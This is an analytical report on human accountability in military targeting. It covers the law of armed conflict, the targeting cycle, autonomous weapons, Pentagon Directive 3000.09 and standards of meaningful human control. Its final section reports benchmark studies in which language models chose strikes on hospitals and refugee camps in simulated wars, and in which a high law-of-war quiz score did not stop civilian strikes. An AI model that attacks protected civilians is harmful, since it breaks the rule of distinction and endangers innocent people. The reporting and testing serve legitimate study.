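# Human accountability and organisational safeguards in military decisions to kill

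## How armed forces decide whom to attack

Targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses whom or what to attack, and by what means. In a modern force, a commander sets the aim of the operation, analysts study the enemy and propose targets, planners and lawyers check the proposals, a commander approves them, and a crew fires. The law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that govern the use of force in war, limits what any of them may do.

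Two kinds of technology have made this process controversial. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems find, rank or describe possible targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Both raise the question of how far decisions to kill should rest with people, though people made fatal targeting errors long before either existed.

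### The three rules

The basic rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) holds that they are also customary law, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Custom matters because some military powers, including the United States, have not ratified the treaty. The U.S. Air Force's targeting manual, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, nevertheless accepts the treaty's definition of a military objective as an accurate statement of custom.

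Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage. A family home, for example, can become a lawful target if the enemy turns it into a command post. The ICRC explains that civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The protocol forbids attacks on fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The Air Force's example of a breach of distinction is a crew that bombs a residential area simply because enemy forces may be somewhere in it.

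Proportionality applies once a target has passed the test of distinction. It bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. An armoured vehicle at a school, for example, is a military objective, but the commander must weigh the likely harm to the people and buildings around it against the advantage of destroying it, and should also consider that harm when choosing a weapon. The rule does not specify how many civilian deaths a given advantage would justify. Proportionality is judged by what the attacker expected, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, and a reckless strike is still unlawful even if no civilians happened to be there.

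Attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. According to the ICRC, these include verifying the objective, giving advance warning unless circumstances rule it out, choosing the objective that endangers civilians least where there is a choice, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be prohibited. When an approved target lies near a school, for instance, American planners may put the aim points closest to the school out of bounds, or allow only certain weapons against them. Defenders also have duties. The main one, according to the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, is to keep military objects away from civilian ones.

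Article 48 of the treaty, reproduced in the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, places the duty of distinction on "the Parties to the conflict", meaning states and armed groups as wholes. The duty to verify a target applies only to those who plan or decide upon an attack. How far down the ranks that duty reaches is disputed. Some states declared that certain precautions bind only commanders above a given level. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) rejected that limit and said the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution, usually up to the moment of attack and sometimes during it. That reading suits the rule's purpose better, since the pilot may be the only person who can see that a bus has just pulled up.

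Legal rules on targeting are not addressed to machines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, states that humans are responsible for legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

### The people around a strike

Authority to attack passes down a chain of command, the line of people from political leaders to the person who fires. In the United States, it passes from the president and the secretary of defense to the commander of a region or theatre, then to the commander of the joint force, the commander of its air component, and the units. Rules of engagement pass down the same chain. These orders set when, where, against whom and with whose approval a force may attack, and they may be stricter than the law but never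 looser. They often reserve sensitive targets, such as a power grid that feeds both an enemy airbase and a city, for a senior approval authority, the person with power to approve a given strike.

The commander is responsible for the decision to attack. The U.S. Air Force describes targeting as a command function that no single specialty may reserve for itself. Intelligence analysts supply most of what the commander knows about a target and help to assess the effects of the strike afterwards. The legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the United States, reviews targets against the law and the rules of engagement and should be available at every stage. The adviser gives advice, but commanders and operators make the final decision.

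The weapons operator, perhaps a pilot or a drone crew, comes last. In a planned strike, authority to engage normally passes to the operator once senior commanders have approved the mission. The operator's unit also has a duty to check that the target information it receives is valid, which can include confirming the coordinates. But other people prepare that information, often far away, and the operator may never speak to the analyst who concluded that the target was a military objective. During Operation Odyssey Dawn, the American part of the 2011 air campaign in Libya, a specialist targeting centre developed about 75 percent of the targets for Major General Margaret Woodward's forces. It also produced about the same share of the collateral damage estimates, the forecasts of civilian harm that staff make before a strike.

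### From objective to assessment

American doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. In the first, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "End State and Commander's Objectives", the commander sets out what the operation should achieve. Every target must serve that aim, and belonging to the enemy is not enough to make something a target.

The next step is target development. Analysts treat the enemy as a set of systems, such as an air defence network, and look for the parts each system depends on. The wider intelligence community then vets the evidence behind each candidate target. Validation is a separate check on whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would be lawful. Staff enter the results on lists. The no-strike list contains protected places such as hospitals and religious buildings, while the restricted list contains places that may be struck only under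 extra conditions, which can include special approval. Staff then list the remaining targets in order of priority for the joint force commander.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match means to targets. The means need not be violent. For example, if the enemy buys satellite images from a third country, diplomats might persuade that country to stop selling them, which would make it unnecessary to bomb the receiving station. In the fourth phase, the commander approves all or part of the target list, and the staff assign forces to it. In the fifth phase, the units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.

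In the final step, assessment, staff judge whether the strike had the intended effect and what should come next. An initial damage report normally follows within 24 hours of information becoming available, whereas a full study of the damaged system can take weeks or months. When nobody can observe the damage in time, staff may estimate it from the weapon's known reliability and accuracy. The Air Force considers this method generally appropriate for all but high-priority targets. Such an estimate may be good enough for deciding whether to strike again, but it cannot show that the wrong people were in the building.

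### Planned strikes and sudden ones

The full cycle applies to planned strikes, which the Air Force calls deliberate targeting. Detailed planning usually starts 72 to 96 hours ahead, although analysts may have studied the target for years. Each daily order covers about 24 hours of flying, and a headquarters typically handles five orders at once: one being assessed, one being carried out and three at different stages of preparation.

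Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for the day's order, and it may have to finish within minutes. Officers call its six steps the kill chain. Sensors find a possible target, analysts "fix" it by confirming its identity and position, and sensors track it. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, check the law, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the likely collateral damage, and obtain approval. The operator then engages the target, and staff assess the result. A strike on a person who moves around still counts as deliberate if planners schedule it in advance, for example by watching a fixed building for days and timing the mission for that person's arrival.

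According to the U.S. Air Force, dynamic targeting follows the same steps as planned targeting, with different timing. The checks made at each step are probably less thorough, however, because the same manual advises staff to save time by running steps in parallel, and notes that an armed drone that finds a target itself may be able to strike without lengthy coordination and approval. Fewer people then look at the evidence, and each has less time. But the crew in a dynamic strike is watching the target in real time, while a planned strike can rely on information that is three days old unless somebody keeps validating it.

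### Where software enters

Sorting intelligence is the least conspicuous use of software. Satellites, drones and intercepted calls yield more material than analysts can review. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe a product from the company Primer that filters intercepted Russian audio, translates it and summarises it in short points. A likely error would be flagging a harmless local expression as suspect. The software only produces a summary, and several people are still involved before any strike.

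Software that proposes targets is much more directly involved in killing. Israel's Lavender system gives individuals a risk score based on data such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Gospel, a companion system, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike, and has played down the technology as little more than a spreadsheet. The practice is spreading. According to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the think-tank cep, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data was being used to train targeting models inside Delta, the country's command platform.

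To choose a weapon, American planners already use standard software to calculate which munition will damage a target and a mandatory tool to estimate collateral damage. More recently, an American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose munitions, according to Blanchard and Bruun. The company says it trained the chatbot on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict.

Other software runs inside the munition. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. If the operator has already chosen the vehicle to attack, the software only completes the flight.

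With some weapons, people decide in advance what type of target to attack and where, and the weapon selects the specific object to hit. Israel's Harpy searches for radar emissions, and an American long-range anti-ship missile can pick one ship out of a group. Some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons, so by those definitions a weapon can be autonomous without AI.

"AI" is too broad a term for this debate, because armed forces also use AI to forecast aircraft repairs and search policy documents. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one such system often doesn't apply to another, and that rules written for "AI" as a whole risk being unworkable. They discuss South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose makers advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. At 24 frames a second, that is a little over nine hours of film. Researchers can investigate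 whether nine hours of images is enough for a weapon to recognise a tank, but the question of whether "military AI" is reliable is too broad to investigate. The term is still of some use, because systems built on machine learning share certain weaknesses: they are opaque, they depend on good data, and they tend to fail in conditions unlike those of their training.

For decisions to kill, the most useful distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun illustrate it with a system that mistakes a civilian for a fighter. An autonomous weapon that makes this mistake attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it. The legal concern with an autonomous weapon is whether the assessments its users made before activating it will still hold when it strikes. Users of a decision-support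 system assess each attack themselves, so the concern is how far they may rely on the system. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. This plainly covers autonomous weapons, but how far it covers software that only advises is unsettled.

Whether a person or a machine decides to attack can depend on how the weapon is set. The American Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Who decides therefore depends on the system, how its users have set it up, and what the operator has the time and authority to refuse.

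### Two separate questions

People who argue about these technologies tend to conflate two questions. One is whether a person must decide on each attack. On this question, diplomats and philosophers defend competing standards of human control. The other is whether the institution around that person keeps accurate lists, makes honest estimates, hears objections and investigates mistakes.

Blanchard and Bruun describe Gospel as a system in which people formally authorise every strike, but the process reportedly does little to slow the move from recommendation to attack. The person approving a strike may therefore exercise little judgement. By contrast, a force might send an autonomous weapon against warships only, for one hour, in open sea empty of civilian traffic, and investigate every use. Nobody would pick the individual ship, yet the institution may be doing its job well. A rule that a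 person must approve every target would permit the hurried approvals and forbid the tightly limited weapon, regardless of which killed fewer civilians.

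## What counts as a human decision to use lethal force

The commander who launches a weapon, the operator who watches it and the officer who approves its target all make decisions, but at different moments and with different knowledge. Governments, diplomats and researchers have proposed several standards for how much human involvement is enough. Four cases show how these standards differ: a landmine, a ship's missile defence in automatic mode, an officer who approves a machine-proposed target within seconds, and a reported release of drones near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine.

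The Bakhmut account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, puts the number of drones at ten and the dead at two or more. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The drones flew to the front line, switched to what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode", and attacked whatever they detected in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that they had no video feed or control link, so nobody could watch or stop them. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*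 (2026). The account remains unconfirmed because it rests on the manufacturer's word and on an inference from bodies found in a heavily contested area, where something else could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy says the company has not repeated the test.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses the phrases human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The loop is the sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches each phrase to a category in American policy.

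With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A homing missile qualifies even if it steers itself after launch. The person must know enough about the target to choose it, and must be able to refuse. The decision comes before firing, so the time available depends on the target and on the pace that superiors set. Because no minimum time is required, both a planner who studies a house for three days and an officer who presses a button after three seconds are in the loop.

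With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. That person must know what the weapon is about to attack and whether it is malfunctioning, and needs a working link and a way to halt it. Having enough time to intervene is the hardest part. If a weapon fires four seconds after detecting a target and the operator needs six seconds to understand the display, the operator can only stop later shots.

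With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The person who activates the weapon must therefore learn everything relevant in advance, including what it reacts to, who may enter the area and how long it will stay active. That person can control only the place, time and settings, and whether to launch at all.

More than one of these phrases can describe the same machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator "in the loop". Different orders could remove the operator from the loop without any change to the drone.

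### The American directive

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It governs the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It applies to non-lethal as well as lethal force. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

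The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system is close to the usual one. Such a system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that the operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording allows for some damage before anyone intervenes. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets and suggest them to the operator, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select.

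The boundary between the two depends on how narrowly the operator has chosen the targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. In a hard case described in Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

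A Russian attack shows how fine the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose its final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that Russian operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a station. Under the American definitions, the drone would be semi-autonomous if the operators had selected those particular tanks, and autonomous if they had only trained it to look for propane tanks. This distinction has little bearing on the crash that killed the three people, since a drone can hit a wall whether a person or software chose its target.

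Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 U.S. government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. The Service adds that human judgement means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

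The directive is fairly clear about what the person must know. Operators and commanders must be trained in what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions, and the display must show them the system's status and which actions are theirs to take. They must be able to switch the system's functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The directive sets no minimum time for the person to think, though it does limit how long the weapon may act. The weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input.

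The standard's flexibility is useful because a crew under missile attack cannot deliberate for as long as planners choosing a house to bomb. Any single threshold would be too strict for the crew or too lax for the planners. But the flexibility also means that outsiders can hardly prove a breach. The standard mainly governs how weapons are designed, so a weapon that allows careful judgement complies even if a unit uses it carelessly, although the unit would still be in breach of its own duty of care.

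Much therefore depends on who checks the design. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate judgement, that it takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

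The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review unless they also have a mode in which they are meant to act autonomously, although the Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering semi-autonomous systems too. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they engage only equipment and are used to defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, or to protect deployed uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The strictest scrutiny thus falls on autonomous weapons that attack people, or that search for targets instead of defending against them.

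### Whether the directive keeps a human in the loop

In June 2026, a Pentagon official made a much stronger claim for the directive. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official's statement to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities.

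The directive's text does not support the claim that it requires a human in the loop. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. The phrase usually means that a person selects each target, but the directive defines a class of weapons for which nobody does so and sets out how officials may approve them. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also interpret the directive as defining an autonomous weapon by whether it can select and engage targets without an operator. If the directive required a human in the loop, no American weapon could lawfully meet that definition, and officials would have no such weapons to approve.

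The claim does not quite fit American practice either. When a Patriot battery is in automatic mode, its operator is on the loop at best. The official may be right about offensive weapons, since Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous ones. The claim is also true if "the loop" includes the decision to activate the weapon, because a person always makes that decision. But by that definition there was also a human in the loop near Bakhmut, so the phrase would not exclude any weapon.

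A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one stated aim of the update is that autonomous weapons should respect the chain of command. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who had the task of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

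Meanwhile, the armed forces are reorganising. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for firming up a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Meaningful human control

International debate has centred on a different standard, meaningful human control. This standard arose from the fear that autonomous weapons might operate unsupervised over wide areas for long periods. It has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier reviews to identify what existing definitions have in common.

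Operators need training, experience and clear information to judge both the weapon and the situation. They need a way to change the weapon's settings, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target. They also need enough time to understand what they see and act on it. The weapon must have proved predictable and reliable in extensive tests, and a system of accountability must cover it from design to disposal.

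This definition is stricter than the American directive about the time an operator must have to intervene. A stop button does not count as control if the operator has no real chance to use it. The definition also includes accountability, so a skilled and attentive operator would not be enough if the institution had no way of dealing with a bad strike.

Hepworth and colleagues think the standard is unsuited to war. Continuous supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a person also gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They also find it somewhat paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then supervise everything they do.

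These objections are strong against a standard of control that requires a live operator throughout the attack, but weaker against one that counts limits people set before launch on place, time and type of target. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons seems to have moved towards the looser standard. It now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its latest text covers control before deployment as well as during it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also points out a weakness in the looser standard. Once jamming cuts the link, the only human control is what people did before launch, and they may never have seen the object that the drone goes on to hit.

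### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with meaningful human command. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for instructions that a commander writes in advance to cover a range of situations, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care. The 2026 version builds instead on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why and leaves them to work out how, but here the subordinate may be a machine.

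A fictional rescue illustrates the idea. A commander needs to send a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, which proposes three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and must send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. It repeats the mission back and sets off. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't arrive, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after learning of it.

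Under this standard, the commander must know what the machine can do and what the mission is for, and must be able to set limits and specify which events require a report. The commander spends most of their time on planning. The machine then works alone until one of those events occurs, and it is not a failure of command if the operator is looking elsewhere during that time.

The detour served a patient who needed urgent surgery and put no bystander at risk. The same freedom is much harder to accept in an attack. Suppose a drone has orders to search one square kilometre for an artillery battery, finds nothing, loses contact, and extends its search into the next village because its commander wanted the battery destroyed. If it killed anyone there by mistake, approval afterwards would not undo the harm. An order to use lethal force would need at least some absolute limits, however well the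 rest of it conveyed its purpose.

Hepworth and colleagues also concede that researchers have not defined, let alone measured, a machine's understanding of a mission, though the proposal depends on the machine interpreting the commander's intent correctly. They list communication between commander and machine as a central requirement, even though their main complaint about control is that links fail in battle. A commander can give an order before the link fails, but a report triggered afterwards may come too late to change anything.

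### Targeting software as part of the weapon

To apply any of these standards, somebody must define what counts as part of the weapon. CSIS argues that officials still wrongly identify the weapon as the drone or missile that delivers the explosion. In a modern network, software separate from the drone or missile can combine sensor data, pick targets and assign a drone to each. CSIS expects such software to do this without an operator soon.

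Current definitions might not cover that arrangement. If software picks a truck and sends its coordinates to a simple drone, which flies there and explodes, the drone has selected nothing, so on its own it doesn't look autonomous. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the truck. The combination clearly meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon only if the software and the drone count as one weapon system. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system" and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software running at a headquarters could fall outside it.

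As a remedy, CSIS proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it, whether it runs inside a munition or as the software that commands one. This is persuasive because the existing definition depends on whether a person selects the target, and moving that selection from the drone to a server does not return it to a person. CSIS also wants the United States to build such networks faster, and to evaluate more systematically how they behave and where they fail.

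Software that only proposes targets is harder to classify. It would not be an autonomous weapon under the CSIS definition, since a person still has to approve. Yet the paper also suggests that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That much broader scope might include a program that translates intercepted calls, and rules that broad would face the problem that Wood and colleagues foresee for rules on "AI" as a whole.

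The directive's own wording allows a middle course. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as suggesting potential targets to operators and ranking those they have selected. If the Pentagon treated a target-proposing program as part of the weapon it serves, the program would need no senior approval, but it would have to meet the rules on testing, training and understandable displays. That seems a reasonable burden for software whose errors can kill. Just Security argues that the definitions need an update more than an overhaul, and it also asks the Pentagon to specify which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

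### The four cases compared

The table applies each standard to the four cases, as if American policy governed them all.

| Case | Loop | Directive's category | Appropriate judgement | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out | Excluded | Standard does not apply | No | No |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | On | Autonomous, operator-supervised; no senior review | Probably | Yes, if the crew has time to stop it | Largely |
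| Officer approves a proposed target in seconds | In | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Design may comply, use may not | No, if the officer cannot understand the target | Unclear |
| Drones near Bakhmut | Out | Autonomous; senior review | Depends on what the launchers knew | No | Doubtful |

Whether a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon is debatable, since a pressure fuse reacts the same way to a soldier and a child and so arguably does not "select" anything. The American directive excludes mines, so it doesn't depend on the answer, but the exclusion only settles which policy applies to mines and doesn't show that a person decides whom a mine kills. The person who laid the mine chose only its location. Nobody can stop it from exploding under a particular person, as meaningful control would require, and it cannot interpret an order or send a report, as command would require.

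By the loop vocabulary, the hurried officer is more involved than the ship's crew, because the officer approves each target while the crew only supervises. By the standard of meaningful human control, the ship may well do better, because its crew can train with the system, test it against the kinds of missile it will face, and turn on the automatic mode only when an attack is likely. Being in the loop guarantees only that someone approved the strike. The officer can formally veto every strike, but with seconds to decide, may have nothing to go on except the machine's own description of the target. The evidence on how often real reviewers are in this position comes later.

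The crew loses its advantage if the system fires before anyone can react and an airliner may be nearby. The crew then supervises in name only, and the human decision is the decision to switch the system on at that place and time. The directive would still exempt the system from senior review if its intended targets were equipment, because the exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use it.

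The directive also leaves unclear whether the officer or the software selected the target. The officer's approval probably counts as selection if the officer really controlled the decision, since the directive allows weapons to suggest targets on that condition. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, so one could still argue that the software selected the man if it identified him and the officer only clicked. The directive has no test for whether the officer's control is real. Meaningful human command does not provide one either, because it is mainly concerned with the commander's orders, and the commander might have authorised quick approvals.

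Near Bakhmut, nobody could intervene after launch, so the drones were not under meaningful human control as it is usually defined. The American directive would not have banned them. They would have counted as autonomous, because "everything in this area" is not a specific target group, and officials would have had to approve them twice or waive the review. The officials' judgement of whether there was enough human judgement would have depended on facts missing from Kokhanovskyy's account, such as how recently anyone had observed the area and whether civilians still lived there.

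The people who launched the drones set a purpose and a boundary, and a defender of meaningful human command could cite both. But the boundary was only geographical, and the drones could not report back. By Kokhanovskyy's description, the drones would kill everything they saw inside the boundary. That would include soldiers trying to surrender, whom the law of armed conflict protects, and nobody was in a position to notice them.

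## Moral and legal arguments over leaving the decision to people

If the drones near Bakhmut had been able to recognise a soldier trying to surrender, and had held their fire, some critics of autonomous weapons would have had less to object to. Others would have objected just as strongly, because they think no machine should choose whom to kill, even if it chooses well. The main arguments for leaving the decision to people rest on legal judgement, dignity and mercy. Another argument, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, depends on how responsibility works in an armed force. The main argument against leaving the decision to people is that machines might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

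### Legal judgement

The legal argument runs through the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper. It has three premises:

1. Only people can fulfil the legal duties that govern attacks, so people must determine whether an attack is lawful.
2. Applying distinction and proportionality takes judgements about context and value that no formula fully captures.
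3. An autonomous weapon has only a general target profile to go by, such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed, and cannot make those judgements.

A person must therefore make them, on information that will still be true when the weapon strikes.

A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and may be attacked, but one who steals them for personal gain remains protected from attack. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. Surrender is also hard to recognise, because the law doesn't specify a single signal for it. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it as a request to talk. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to aim it. A fighter can also become a protected person within seconds,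 long after somebody switched the weapon on.

Critics can reply that the law does not require a fresh judgement at the moment of firing. A commander can judge in advance that anything matching a certain profile in a certain stretch of sea will be an enemy warship. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement and focus less on what an operator can do after activation. The ICRC partly agrees. It treats every strike as an attack that begins at activation, so whoever activates the weapon must assess at that point whether every strike it could make, throughout its area and period of operation, would be lawful.

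The ICRC argues that nobody can make such an assessment without strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, but a target profile for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed will also fit trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's position seems right for trucks and people on foot, given what target profiles can capture today. It also makes the stronger claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender, but gives no figures for how reliably soldiers do so. The argument holds without this claim if the burden of proof falls on those who want to deploy the weapon, because nobody has shown that a machine can reliably make that assessment.

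### A ban on weapons aimed at people

The ICRC therefore proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, as well as any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. They would also need limits on time and area, and a human supervisor who can step in.

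The law also forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a force could breach this rule by releasing swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrendering or unconscious soldiers and so would keep attacking them.

States have treated weapons aimed at people more strictly before. The 1997 mine ban treaty covers mines that a person sets off, and states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. The ICRC wants the new ban in place before anyone develops anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but if Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test is true, someone already has. The ICRC (2026) reports that states failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate for negotiations. Two weeks later, a post on its law blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), renewed the call for the ban.

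The campaign group Article 36 also supports a ban on targeting people, but its *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that this alone would not be sufficient. A weapon that attacks only vehicles, for example, can still kill civilians in a nearby car.

### Tests of language models

Testing can partly answer whether software can apply the rules, and researchers have begun to test language models. The results apply mainly to decision-support systems, since an autonomous weapon need not contain a language model. They have some urgency because ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the Iran war through a military platform called the Maven Smart System.

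*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) is a benchmark that tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 per model. Each conflict was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and one model played all six countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as a power plant, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

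All three models attacked civilian targets:

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

A simulation allowed at most 252 actions, so these strikes were a small share of what the models did, but even one deliberate attack on a working hospital would ordinarily be a war crime. The models also became more tolerant of harm, as the average expected casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes, and only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed from each other by a statistically clear margin.

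Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, because half the available actions were strikes. The casualty figures are rough averages of three past incidents for each type of target. The models were general-purpose versions not adapted for military use. The simulation also left out uncertainty about targets. A model that chose "refugee camp" had been told what it was attacking, so the benchmark measures whether models will break the rule of distinction, not whether they can tell a refugee camp from a barracks.

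A newer test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 percent. Models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. One question describes a strike that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules of proportionality and precautions, so a model can choose it without being able to assess whether 15 casualties would be excessive. GPT-4o attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations, so its joint-best score on this test evidently did not ensure that it followed the rules.

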